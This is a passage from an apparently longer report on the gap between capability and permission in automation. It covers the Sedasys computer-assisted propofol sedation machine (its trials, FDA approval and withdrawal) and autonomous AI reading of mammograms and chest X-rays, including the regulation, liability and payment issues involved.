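The floors that remain do narrower jobs. CME announced in May 2021 that the pits it had closed for the pandemic would stay closed, except the Eurodollar options pit, which had reopened in August 2020. That pit later switched to options on the interest rate that replaced the Eurodollar benchmark. Cboe, a Chicago options exchange, decided in 2021 to keep its floor as long as customers found it useful, particularly for large and complex orders. The London Metal Exchange proposed closing its trading ring that year but reopened it after customers objected. Traders there meet for short sessions that help set reference prices for metals.

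The NYSE has the best-known surviving trading floor, although its floor brokers have fallen from about 2,000 a few decades ago to a few hundred. They still handle late orders for the closing auction, but since August 29, 2025, they have entered those orders exclusively through software that automates the process (Lichoulas 2025, *NYSE Closing Auction*). Investors who want the later deadline must still go through a floor broker.

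## Automated sedation for colonoscopy

Electronic trading took over most of the markets that allowed it. By contrast, hardly anyone used Sedasys, a machine that sedated patients for colonoscopy, after the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 2013. A few hospitals bought it, and its maker, Johnson & Johnson, withdrew it in March 2016.

Sedasys never ran unattended, unlike some later medical AI that regulators have allowed to act alone. A nurse operated it on a physician's orders and watched the patient throughout. It was meant to let that nurse give propofol, a drug that American hospitals normally left to anesthesiologists and nurse anesthetists. As with smaller train crews, the delay to measure is therefore how long a less specialized team had to wait for permission once it could do the job.

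### Why propofol needed an anesthesiologist

American gastroenterologists traditionally had a nurse inject the sedative midazolam with an opioid painkiller such as fentanyl. These drugs wear off slowly. Michael Basista, a gastroenterologist in Toledo, Ohio, told the Washington Post that explaining results in the recovery area was a waste of time because patients never remembered the conversation (Frankel 2015, *New machine could one day replace anesthesiologists*).

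Propofol acts faster than midazolam and fentanyl and wears off within minutes. But a slightly larger dose can turn sedation into general anesthesia, and the patient may stop breathing. Unlike the other two drugs, propofol has no reversal agent. Its American label therefore allows only people trained in general anesthesia to give it, because they know how to keep a patient's airway open and breathe for the patient if necessary.

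Anesthesia staff attended about 14 percent of American colonoscopies in 2003, more than 30 percent in 2009 and nearly 50 percent in 2013 (Ready, 2016, *Anesthesia Use for Colonoscopy Attracts New Scrutiny*). Frankel put the cost at $1.1 billion in 2009 and reported anesthesia fees of up to $2,000 per patient, compared with $150 to $200 for each use of Sedasys.

The typical fee must have been much lower than $2,000. Americans have about 14 million colonoscopies a year. If anesthesia staff attended 30 percent of them, $1.1 billion works out to about $260 per attended procedure. This estimate is rough and combines figures from different studies, but it suggests that Sedasys would have saved far less per patient than the highest fees implied.

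### How Sedasys controlled the dose

Sedasys measured the patient's blood oxygen, exhaled carbon dioxide, breathing rate, heart rate and blood pressure. It also tested whether the patient could respond. Every three to five minutes, a voice in an earpiece and a vibrating handset prompted the patient to squeeze the handset. A slow squeeze, or none, suggested that the sedation was too deep. If a patient was deaf or had severe arthritis, the nurse checked for a response instead and entered the result.

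The physician set the propofol rate, starting at no more than 75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2013), the machine calculated a loading dose, gave it over three minutes and then continued at the chosen rate. At 50 micrograms, an 80-kilogram patient would get 4 milligrams a minute. The nurse could press a button to give an extra dose for a painful moment (20 milligrams for the same patient), but had to wait 90 seconds before giving another.

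If blood oxygen fell below 96 percent, the machine increased the patient's oxygen flow from 2 liters a minute to 8. At 92 percent it sounded an alarm and paused the propofol, then resumed it at a lower rate once the patient recovered. If oxygen fell further or breathing stopped, it cut off the propofol until a clinician restarted it.

Sedasys could never raise the infusion rate by itself, as Lin, La Selva and colleagues (2017) stress in *One year experience with computer-assisted propofol sedation for colonoscopy*. A clinician had to order each increase, at least three minutes after the last, and the machine could block the increase if the patient was slow to respond. Too little propofol leaves a patient uncomfortable, which the staff will notice, while too much can stop the patient's breathing.

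A patient who doesn't squeeze is probably too deeply sedated, but the squeeze test was also a poor guide to when a patient needed more sedation, because one who squeezes promptly may already be comfortable. Physicians can also anticipate painful parts of the procedure. *Robotic Anesthesia*, a 2014 editorial, noted that the machine could not adjust for discomfort in advance.

Clinicians therefore did much of the dosing. In the main trial, they gave at least one extra dose in 77 percent of colonoscopies, and these doses made up 27 percent of the propofol given. The FDA wrote that only the 90-second wait could block an extra dose, and that low oxygen in the patient could not. Lin and colleagues, who used the machine for a year, wrote that poor breathing also blocked extra doses.

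### The trial of 1,000 patients

Ethicon Endo-Surgery, the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary that developed Sedasys, ran the trial at eight sites between March and October 2007. It randomly assigned 496 patients to Sedasys and 504 to midazolam with an opioid. Most were having a colonoscopy, and 279 an upper endoscopy, in which a physician passes a camera down the throat to the stomach. In both groups, a nurse without training in general anesthesia gave the drugs under a gastroenterologist's direction.

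The main measure combined how far a patient's blood oxygen fell below 90 percent with how long it stayed there. Twenty seconds at 85 percent, for example, would add about 100 to the score. The FDA's summary gives these results for colonoscopy:

| | Sedasys with propofol | Midazolam with an opioid |
|---|---|---|
| Average oxygen-loss score | 17.8 | 98.8 |
| Patients with oxygen below 90 percent for more than 15 seconds | 5 percent | 15 percent |
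| Patients who stopped breathing for more than 30 seconds | 35 percent | 33 percent |
| Average recovery time | 2.7 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Physician satisfaction, out of 100 | 92.4 | 75.8 |
| Patient satisfaction, out of 100 | 92.5 | 90.5 |

Two sites had much worse oxygen scores than the rest in both groups, but Sedasys still did better when those sites were excluded. For upper endoscopy, its advantage was smaller and could have been due to chance.

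Patients stopped breathing about equally often in both groups, so the machine's advantage probably came partly from automatically increasing the oxygen flow and not from better dosing. The other group received at least 2 liters of oxygen a minute, but without automatic increases. The faster recovery would also be expected with propofol, whether a machine or a person gives it.

Twelve patients on Sedasys became more deeply sedated than intended, compared with five in the other group. If both methods carried the same risk, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in seven. Sedation caused no serious harm to any of the 496 patients on Sedasys, but that shows only that the rate of serious harm is probably below about 6 per thousand. A rate near that limit would be far too high for a screening test in healthy people.

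### Five years at the FDA

Ethicon applied for approval in March 2008. In May 2009 a panel of outside experts voted 8 to 2 for approval with conditions, but the FDA turned the machine down in February 2010 and issued a formal denial that October. The agency considered the cases of deep sedation a serious warning about letting staff without anesthesia training give propofol. Ethicon had proposed a training program, but the FDA objected that no study had tested whether it worked.

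The American Society of Anesthesiologists supported the rejection. Becker's Hospital Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device* lists the society's objections: there was too little safety data, the machine's measurements had limits, and the machine could not prevent or manage a loss of consciousness. Anesthesiologists had income to protect, and Frankel reported that they had lobbied against Sedasys for years, but FDA reviewers with no income at stake shared their main concern.

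Ethicon appealed, and the FDA's *SEDASYS Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation System; Ethicon Endo-Surgery, Incorporated's Petition for Review* (2011) sets out the arguments. Five patients on Sedasys had briefly been under general anesthesia, compared with one in the other group. Ethicon replied that none of the five had stopped breathing or lost oxygen, and that the trial had already tested the training because the trial staff had received it. The first reply weakens the second, because if none of the five got into difficulty, their cases could not show how well the staff would have rescued a patient who did.

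The FDA also thought Ethicon should have compared Sedasys with propofol given by people trained in general anesthesia. Ethicon answered that it had compared Sedasys with the method it would replace. A post on The Health Care Blog objected that physicians would naturally prefer Sedasys in Ethicon's trial, because only the Sedasys patients got propofol.

Ethicon's trial was a fair test for patients who would otherwise have had midazolam. It could not show whether a nurse using the machine was as safe as an anesthesiologist, and by then a growing share of patients had one.

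In late 2011, Ethicon dropped its appeal before the hearing when the FDA agreed to review its denial quickly, according to FDAnews' *Ethicon Drops Sedasys PMA Appeal As FDA Agrees to “Expeditious” Review* (2011). The FDA approved Sedasys on May 3, 2013, five years after the application, but only for light to moderate sedation during colonoscopy and upper endoscopy, in adults who were healthy or had mild disease. One trained member of the team had to manage the sedation and do nothing else. An anesthesia professional also had to be available on site.

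The FDA might have dropped that last condition based on the results of two further studies it ordered, one of 866 patients and one of 7,430. A single confirmed failure to respond to an alarm in the smaller study would have kept the condition in place. That study had only 51 patients when it ended, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Sedasys Post Approval Study Users Response to System Alarms*, and the FDA lists both studies as terminated.

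### What hospitals found

Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle began using Sedasys in September 2014, and by December was using it for almost all low-risk outpatient procedures. Lin and colleagues, who worked there, reported on 2,677 colonoscopies from the first year. Patients spent an average of 31 minutes in the recovery unit, compared with 46 minutes for midazolam patients the year before. When they arrived in the unit, 83 percent were awake, compared with 49 percent of the midazolam patients.

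Two patients briefly needed mask ventilation, but sedation seriously harmed no one. One physician called an anesthesiologist, but the patient recovered before the anesthesiologist had to intervene. The hospital had no complication figures for the earlier patients, and several of the researchers had consulted for Sedasys. Still, with no serious harm among 2,677 patients, the rate is probably below about 1 per thousand, a much tighter limit than the trial's.

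In Toledo, Frankel watched a nurse repeatedly tell a sedated patient to take a deep breath because the machine's low-oxygen alarm kept sounding. The patient was fine, and an anesthesiologist would probably have tolerated the same readings. But the recovery beds, once full of drowsy patients, were mostly empty. The hospital thought it could add two or three colonoscopies to the 15 it did in each suite every day.

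At both hospitals, Sedasys mainly replaced midazolam rather than anesthesiologists. Basista had usually sedated patients himself, partly because anesthesiologists were hard to find. The hospitals therefore paid for a better drug and faster recovery, but could save little on anesthesia fees.

Virginia Mason did about 300 procedures a month with Sedasys and cut overtime in its recovery room by more than $14,000 a month, or around $47 per procedure. Frankel reported that each use of the machine cost much more than that, $150 to $200. Seeing more patients each day might have made up the difference.

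### Why so few hospitals used it

Only four American hospitals were using Sedasys in May 2015, partly because the advisory panel had asked for a controlled launch and the company was moving cautiously. It had presented the machine at the anesthesiologists' annual meeting in October 2014, according to Becker's ASC's *Sedasys launches computer assisted personalized sedation system* (2014). Johnson & Johnson withdrew the machine seventeen months after that meeting because sales were weak. Most innovations take more than a decade to spread, so this was too soon to tell how many hospitals would eventually have wanted it.

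Payment rules were probably the biggest obstacle. When an anesthesiologist attends a colonoscopy, the insurer usually pays a separate fee. A clinic that switched to Sedasys would pay for the machine and its supplies, while the insurer would keep much of the saving. Track owners and train companies on main-line railways have a similar problem. Lin and colleagues wrote that endoscopy practices had significant financial incentives to keep using anesthesia staff. Ready quotes a journal editorial that called anesthesia services profitable for some physicians who perform the procedures.

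The conditions of approval further reduced the savings. A clinic without an anesthesia professional on site could not use the machine, and a hospital had to keep such a professional available. One professional could cover several rooms, so a large hospital could still save some money. Jeffrey Apfelbaum, an anesthesiologist at the University of Chicago, told Ready he wasn't sure the savings would cover the cost of Ethicon's electrode pads and prefilled drug cassettes.

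Some physicians also wanted deeper or faster sedation. Mahmoud and Mason (2018), in *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics*, blame the machine's failure on its inability to raise the dose, its slow dosing schedule and its restriction to moderate sedation. Anesthesia staff often give 100 to 150 micrograms of propofol per kilogram per minute, well above the machine's highest starting rate. In two early studies of Sedasys, procedures lasted less than seven minutes on average, so the three-minute loading dose and the three-minute wait between increases could together take up most of a procedure.

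Colonoscopy patients at Virginia Mason received an average of 251 milligrams of propofol, compared with 105 in the trial, which is consistent with a demand for deeper sedation. However, its physicians had also largely stopped giving fentanyl beforehand, which may explain part of the difference. The physicians were still happy with the machine, and the nurses became its strongest supporters. Light sedation therefore did not make Sedasys unusable, though it may have put off other buyers.

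Anesthesiologists' opposition mattered more before approval than after. They had helped make the case for the restrictions, and an administrator in Toledo had to overcome staff objections before the hospital could use the machine. But once approval looked likely, their society stopped opposing the machine outright and asked for restrictive guidelines instead. Apfelbaum, who helped lead the society's committee on Sedasys, was preparing to try the machine when Johnson & Johnson withdrew it.

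The 2015 recall was probably a minor factor. According to ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS*, some users had damaged the control unit's plastic by cleaning it with disinfectants that the instructions did not allow. The FDA put the recall in its most serious class, but it began only in May 2015, when sales were already slow, and Virginia Mason kept using its machines. Ethicon told Ready that safety concerns had played no part in the withdrawal.

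Corporate restructuring better explains the timing, though Sedasys would probably have survived if it had been selling well. In early 2016 Johnson & Johnson announced about 3,000 job cuts in its medical device business, and soon afterward it withdrew Sedasys to concentrate on products with more potential for growth, as Gapinski reports in *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System*.

The American conditions can't be the whole explanation, because Europe and Canada had approved Sedasys in May 2010. Yet Lin and colleagues wrote that nobody had used such a system in routine practice before they did. Gastroenterologists in Germany had little need for it. *Autonomous Nervous Response During Sedation in Colonoscopy* reports that they used propofol in 97 percent of sedated colonoscopies, and describes sedation by nurses without an anesthesiologist as safe and widely accepted.

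In the United States, much of the machine's appeal was that it let gastroenterologists use propofol within the rules. Virginia Mason's staff later found they could do without the machine. In late 2016 they switched to ordinary programmable pumps, with a nurse following the same dosing and safety rules. They had treated more than 200 patients this way when Lin and colleagues wrote their report, though the nurses already had two years of experience with Sedasys.

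### Computer-controlled anesthesia since Sedasys

Before Sedasys was withdrawn, researchers at the University of British Columbia had built iControl-RP, an experimental system that monitored brain waves and automated more of the work than Sedasys did. They had also tested it on children, according to The Washington Post's *We are convinced the machine can do better than human anesthesiologists* (2015).

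Later studies also compared automatic dosing with dosing by anesthesiologists. In *Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium* (2023), a computer managed unconsciousness, pain relief and muscle relaxation together. It did no worse than anesthesiologists on any of the three and kept them all within their target ranges 87 percent of the time.

Results during burn surgery were less impressive. *Clinical efficacy and safety of automatic remifentanil administration* (2025) reports a randomized trial in which automatic painkiller dosing kept the depth of anesthesia within its target range 37 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent under standard care. The difference could easily be due to chance.

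*Robotic Anesthesia* argued in 2014 that only regulation, not performance or safety, was holding back fully automated anesthesia. Sedasys gives reason to doubt this, because it was not widely used even after it was approved, though it was a simpler machine that worked under supervision.

A less ambitious form of computer control has spread much further. In target-controlled infusion, the anesthesiologist chooses a drug concentration, and a computer uses details such as the patient's age and weight to calculate how fast to pump the drug. This makes the anesthesiologist's work easier, but the anesthesiologist stays in the room. Mahmoud and Mason reported in 2018 that clinicians used this method on millions of patients a year and that it was routine in many countries, though not in the United States.

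## Artificial intelligence in radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies much of modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the physicians who interpret medical images. He called it "completely obvious" that AI would do the work better within five years, or ten at most. Ten years later, American hospitals can't hire enough radiologists. The number of radiologists has grown by about 10 percent since the forecast, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. Their average pay rose 9 percent in 2025, to $571,000. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 jobs, about a fifth of which had been open for more than 60 days.

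The amount of radiology work has grown faster than the number of radiologists. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* cites one study in which the workload of radiologists on call for emergency departments quadrupled between 2006 and 2020, and another in which the workload of academic radiologists rose 60 percent between 2008 and 2020. Employers this short of staff will probably have radiologists use any time that AI saves to read more images.

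Hinton said in 2025 that he had been speaking only about image analysis. Radiologists also advise other physicians, monitor patients and, in some specialties, perform procedures, so AI could take over image reading without eliminating the occupation. Employment figures are therefore a poor test of whether AI can read images.

### Four kinds of software

The oldest kind of radiology software marks suspicious areas for a radiologist to inspect. Vendors have sold it for mammograms since around 2000. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, paid extra for its use, and most mammography centers bought it. But a 2015 study of more than 600,000 American mammograms found that it had not helped radiologists detect more cancers. Newer products of this kind rely on much better models. One is DeepHealth's software for chest X-rays, which the FDA cleared in September 2026, according to Imaging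 Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026).

Other software moves images that may show an emergency to the top of the queue so that a radiologist reads them sooner. A third kind drafts the report, which the radiologist edits and signs. In all of these uses, a physician looks at every image, so they count as supervised operation however good the software is. Autonomous reading is the only use in which the AI issues the result without a physician reviewing the image.

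### Clearing the normal images

An autonomous system doesn't have to decide every case. More than 99 percent of screening mammograms show no cancer, so software can save a lot of work by clearing only the exams that look least suspicious. It scores each exam by how suspicious it looks, and its operators choose a cutoff that very few cancers fall below. The software reports the exams below the cutoff as normal, and radiologists read the rest.

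Suppose 100,000 women attend screening and 700 of them have a cancer visible on the mammogram. The software clears the 60 percent of exams that score below its cutoff, and 98 percent of the cancers score above it (a sensitivity of 98 percent). Radiologists then read 40,000 exams containing 686 cancers, and the other 14 cancers are among the 60,000 exams that nobody reads. A woman whose exam the software clears has about a 1 in 4,300 chance of having a missed cancer, compared with a 1 in 143 chance of having a visible cancer among all the women screened. If raising the cutoff to clear 70 percent of exams lowers sensitivity to 96 percent, radiologists read 10,000 fewer exams and the number of missed cancers doubles to 28.

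Not all of these cancers count against the software, because radiologists would have missed some of them too. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* reports what would have happened in Norway if an AI system had cleared the 70 percent of exams with the lowest scores. Those exams included 107 of the 5,977 cancers that radiologists had found at screening and 625 of the 1,812 interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. Together, these make up 9 percent of all the cancers. But radiologists had also cleared the 625, perhaps often because there was nothing yet to see. The software would therefore have missed 107 cancers that radiologists caught, or about one for every 9,500 exams.

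Clearing normal images saves much less work in a hospital, where more of the patients are ill. Danish researchers tested ChestLink, a system that clears normal chest X-rays, on images from 1,529 hospital patients, 72 percent of whom had abnormal X-rays. ChestLink's sensitivity was 99 percent, but it correctly cleared only 120 patients, about 8 percent of the total. It also cleared 10 patients whose X-rays were abnormal, so about 1 in 13 of the results it would have issued alone was wrong. But only one of the 10 had a critical finding, and the hospitals' own reports had missed far more abnormalities than the software did.

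### The screening trials

In most European screening programs, two radiologists read every mammogram. Researchers in several countries have tested whether AI can take over some of this reading:

| Study | Women | Who read the exams AI rated low-risk | Cancers found, compared with standard reading | Reading by radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden (MASAI) | 105,934 | One radiologist | 29 percent more | 44 percent less |
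| Germany (PRAIM) | 461,818 | Two radiologists | 18 percent more | Same number of readings |
| Denmark | About 119,000 | One radiologist | 17 percent more | 33.5 percent less |
| Spain | 31,301 | Nobody, under the AI strategy | 15 percent more | 63.6 percent less |

The Swedish trial has the strongest design because it assigned women to the two methods at random. The AI decided whether one or two radiologists would read each exam and marked suspicious areas for them. The researchers then waited two years to count the interval cancers, which are the best available measure of what a screening program misses. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93. The difference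 could be due to chance, since the true effect could plausibly be anything from 35 percent fewer interval cancers with AI to 18 percent more. An 18 percent increase is just inside the 20 percent limit that the researchers had set in advance.

Sensitivity was also higher with AI, at 80.5 percent compared with 73.8 percent, and specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups. This is good evidence that AI can replace the second radiologist for most women, but weaker evidence that it can replace both, since a radiologist still read every mammogram.

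The German study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), was larger but not randomized. Radiologists at 12 sites chose whether to use the AI for each exam, and the researchers adjusted statistically for differences between the exams. The study found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and slightly fewer women in the AI group were called back for more tests. Much of the gain was in ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond a milk duct and sometimes never would. Detection of these rose 68 percent. Detection of invasive cancers rose 8 percent, an increase that could be due to chance. Some of the extra diagnoses may therefore not have benefited the women. In Sweden, by contrast, most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones.

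Eisemann and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the exams that the AI tagged as normal had been cleared without any human reading. The AI tagged 262,055 exams, or 57 percent, as normal. Of the 2,881 cancers that radiologists detected, 45 were among these exams, so automatic clearing would have missed one detected cancer for about every 5,800 exams cleared. The AI also warned radiologists when they were about to pass an exam that it had rated highly suspicious. In the group that used the AI, these warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses, while only 20 cancers were found among the exams tagged as normal. The estimated detection rate with automatic clearing was therefore still 17 percent higher than in the group without AI.

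The share of reading time saved would have been smaller than the share of exams tagged as normal. Radiologists in the AI group spent an average of 39 seconds on an exam with the tag and 67 seconds on one without it. About 59 percent of that group's exams had the tag, but they took up only 46 percent of the reading time.

Denmark's Capital Region compared women screened before it introduced AI with those screened afterward. Cancer detection rose and fewer women had to return for more tests. But other things can change between two periods, and *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* advises caution about gains measured this way.

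The Spanish trial came closest to testing autonomous reading. Researchers compared two strategies on every woman's exam. One was ordinary double reading. In the other, exams that the AI rated low-risk counted as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports that the AI strategy found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 for ordinary double reading. The AI strategy also recalled 14.8 percent more women, which exceeded the trial's limit. The increase came from ordinary mammograms, while the recall rate did not change for digital breast tomosynthesis, which produces a three-dimensional image.

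One possible reason for extra recalls is that clearing the easy exams leaves a higher share of cancers among the rest. In the German study, radiologists found cancer in about 6 in 1,000 women. Among the exams without a normal tag, they found it in about 14 in 1,000. A radiologist who knows the software has already removed the safest cases may become more suspicious of the others. Each extra recall means further tests, such as an ultrasound scan, which use up some of the time saved on reading.

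### Do the results hold elsewhere?

A cutoff that works at one hospital may be wrong at another. Researchers tested Google's mammography AI on 115,973 old exams from five British screening services. It detected 54 percent of cancers, compared with 44 percent for the first radiologist, but raised slightly more false alarms. Both detection rates are low because the researchers counted cancers that appeared up to 39 months later. They then ran the AI on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without affecting patients' care. According to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the cutoff needed resetting because the new data differed so much from the old.

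Resetting the cutoff doesn't always help. Blum, Morant and colleagues found in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* that the AI did poorly on one type of mammography machine even with a cutoff set for that type. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools many studies and estimates that AI has about an 89 percent chance of scoring a random exam with cancer above a random exam without cancer. In a new setting, however, that chance could be anywhere from 73 to 96 percent.

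This uncertainty is more dangerous when nobody reads the cleared exams. If sensitivity in the example above fell from 98 to 95 percent after a clinic bought new equipment, missed cancers would rise from 14 to 35 per 100,000 women. The clinic might not find out until the women developed symptoms a year or two later. A radiologist who still read those exams would catch some of the cancers and might notice that something was wrong.

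Screening mammography is also an unusually simple job, because it has to answer only one question, whether the woman may have breast cancer. A chest X-ray can show a collapsed lung, a fracture, a misplaced tube or any of hundreds of other findings. Suppose software checks for 100 of them, with a false positive rate of only 1 percent for each. If the errors are independent, 63 percent of healthy patients will get at least one false finding. Running a separate trial for every finding would also be infeasible, the head of Cognita, which makes report-drafting software, told Palmer (2026) in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*.

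AI-drafted reports still contain many errors. Eun Kyoung Hong, a chest radiologist at Stanford, estimates in RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays* that 15 to 20 percent of them include something unsupported, such as a comparison with an earlier scan that never took place. In one study she cites, chest radiologists accepted 64 percent of more than 1,500 drafts without changes. When she compared four models herself, the share of acceptable drafts ranged from 28 to 67 percent. She expects developers to solve the problem of invented findings soon, and her figures may already be out of date because these models are improving quickly.

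Results also depend on how physicians use the software. In a trial of nearly 12,000 chest X-rays, an AI assistant reduced the average reading time from 189 to 160 seconds, a useful gain but unlikely to threaten anyone's job. Physicians may also trust the software too much. In a German experiment, 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing what they believed was an AI's suggestion. The most experienced chose the right category 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46 percent of the time when it was wrong. But in the German screening study, radiologists accepted only about half of the warnings they saw.

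AI's capability therefore depends on the task. By about 2023, it could clear the lowest-risk mammograms in an organized screening program, at least at sites that had checked it on their own equipment. The software in the German study already did this well between 2021 and 2023, although nobody could be confident of that until the results came out in 2025. AI could probably also clear some normal chest X-rays by 2022. It can't yet report everything on an ordinary chest X-ray reliably enough to work alone, so that task has no capability date.

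### Permission in Europe

In the spring of 2022, ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received the CE mark, which a medical device needs before its maker can sell it in the European Union. ChestLink may report a chest X-ray without a radiologist if it finds no abnormality, and it passes all the others to a radiologist. The Danish test appeared the following year, so European approval came before much of the independent evidence.

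Certification for mammograms took longer. On September 2, 2026, the Berlin company Vara (2026) announced the first CE certification for AI that reports screening mammograms as normal without radiologist review. At least one radiologist must still read every exam that the system does not classify as clearly normal. The certificate covers only organized screening, not women who come in with a lump or other symptoms.

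Vara supplied the software for the German study, and its technology chief, Stefan Bunk, co-wrote the study. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that the study tested AI-supported double reading, which differs from the use now certified. The objection is fair, although Eisemann and colleagues also simulated automatic clearing with the same data. The simulation could not show how radiologists would behave once they saw only the remaining exams.

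Vara also built a monitoring system to handle changes in equipment. It tracks mammography hardware, daily performance, cancer detection and recall rates, and returns a site to full human reading if they move outside set limits. The system should catch a sudden change in the AI's scores. A slow loss of sensitivity would be harder to detect, because cancers are rare and those in exams no human read come to light late.

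If the capability date was about 2023, certification came roughly three years later. Much of that time went into collecting evidence. The Swedish trial, for example, finished enrolling women in December 2022, but its results on interval cancers could not be published until January 2026.

The certificate also doesn't require any screening program to use the software, and some countries' guidelines forbid it. Germany's binding national guideline calls for two independent readings of each exam. The permission date for a German clinic will therefore be the year that guideline changes. From August 2028, the EU's AI Act will also require human oversight of such devices.

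### Permission in the United States

American law is much stricter about mammograms. The Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992 and the FDA's regulations require a qualified physician to interpret them. The physician must have special training and read at least 960 mammograms every two years. Even if the FDA found Vara's system safe, an American clinic could not let it clear a mammogram alone unless the law changed.

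Congress passed the act because the quality of mammography varied widely, long before anyone expected a machine to read a mammogram. The act is a clear case of an old rule blocking a newer technology. But American clinics would also need new evidence before letting AI read alone, because they usually have one radiologist read each mammogram, while most European trials compared AI with double reading and kept at least one human reader.

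No comparable federal law covers chest X-rays, so the FDA has more freedom to allow AI to read them autonomously. In 2020 the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) wrote to the agency that autonomous radiology AI was premature. They doubted that the FDA could assure its safety without more rigorous testing and monitoring. Radiologists had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the later problems with new hospitals and equipment suggest that they were right about monitoring.

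The FDA has remained cautious even about software that radiologists supervise. In April 2026, AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reported that the agency had rejected arguments for exempting radiology AI from its usual review before sale. The rejected arguments included a broad claim that users could detect problems with the software's performance.

In 2026 the FDA gave "breakthrough" designations to two products that draft reports on chest X-rays, Cognita's in March and Aidoc's First Read in June. Aidoc's designation covers detecting and describing four life-threatening findings. Harrison.ai announced its own designation in November, in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). The designation gives a developer more contact with the agency and a faster review, but does not allow it to sell the product. Radiology practices have used the Cognita and Aidoc tools only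 in research studies, and First Read was still investigational at the end of November, according to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026).

The FDA has been more willing to clear narrower tools. *How Far Away are AI-Generated Pathology Reports?* (Discoveries in Health Policy, 2026), an AI-written review, reports that in July the agency cleared DeepHealth software that drafts the findings and conclusions of a breast ultrasound report. The radiologist keeps control of the final assessment. Breast ultrasound has a standard vocabulary and a limited set of features to describe, so a draft is easier to check than one for a chest X-ray.

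### The argument over chest X-rays

At RSNA's 2025 meeting, two radiologists debated letting AI report chest X-rays on its own. Warren Gefter argued that current models are not accurate, reliable or comprehensive enough to work alone. Saurabh Jha replied that physicians no longer use chest X-rays to make diagnoses, so reporting them doesn't require a medical degree, and that AI is more than capable of doing it. In an informal poll by the meeting's newspaper, 68.4 percent of respondents sided with Gefter and 31.6 percent with Jha.

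Jha's argument depends on why the X-ray was ordered. If a physician only wants to confirm that a tube is in the right place, and will order a CT scan whenever something is unclear, a missed detail does little harm. The argument is less convincing when early lung cancer appears on an X-ray ordered for another reason, because the patient may never get a CT scan if the report says the lungs are normal.

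Hong, whom RSNA asked to comment on the debate, thinks AI is a strong assistant but not ready to work alone. She wants it to stop inventing findings entirely before it does. That is a stricter standard than anyone applies to radiologists, who also make mistakes. A fairer test would be whether AI's errors, including invented findings, harm patients more than radiologists' errors do. Gefter and Jha may disagree less than the poll suggests, because software could clear the most obviously normal X-rays, as ChestLink does, long before it could write every report.

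### Liability and payment

Hong also points out that no legal framework assigns responsibility when AI misses something. A radiologist who signs a report that AI drafted remains responsible for it. But if software clears an exam alone and misses a cancer, the patient might sue the developer, the hospital or both, and courts have little experience with such cases.

Even very accurate software could expose its developer to many lawsuits. At the rate in the earlier example, software clearing exams for a program of a million women would miss 140 cancers. Radiologists might miss just as many, but the claims would be spread over hundreds of physicians and their insurers. With autonomous software, one company could face all of the claims. A hospital might therefore keep a radiologist in the process partly to have somebody insured for the mistake.

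American payment rules also favor keeping the radiologist. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. A hospital that let software clear X-rays without a physician's reading would lose these payments and still have to buy the software.

In Diagnostic Imaging's *Could Autonomous AI Lead to 'Dramatic Shifts in Compensation' for Breast Radiologists?* (2026), the breast radiologist Wendie Berg suggests that autonomous AI could sharply change the income of radiologists who earn a fee for each exam. Based on the German reading times, if AI cleared 59 percent of the exams, these radiologists would lose 59 percent of their fees but save only 46 percent of their reading time, because the cleared exams are the quick ones. At the same fee per exam, their pay per hour of reading would fall by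 about a quarter. Insurers could raise the fee for the harder exams, though that would use up some of the savings.

### An eye test without a specialist

The FDA has allowed autonomous AI elsewhere in medicine. In April 2018 it authorized IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. An employee in an ordinary doctor's office photographs the patient's eyes and, without a physician interpreting the photographs, the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year.

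In the main trial, with 900 patients at primary care sites, the system detected 87 percent of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90 percent of the others. The FDA could accept the missed cases because many people with diabetes never have the recommended yearly eye exam, so the alternative was often no test at all. In a later trial with 164 young people with diabetes, everyone offered the AI test on the spot completed it, while 22 percent of those referred to an eye specialist had an exam within six months.

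The system also avoided several of the obstacles in radiology. It looks for one disease, and it works in offices where no specialist was being paid to read images. Its developer accepted liability for the software's errors. American insurers have had a billing code for such tests since 2021, and Medicare set a national price the following year.

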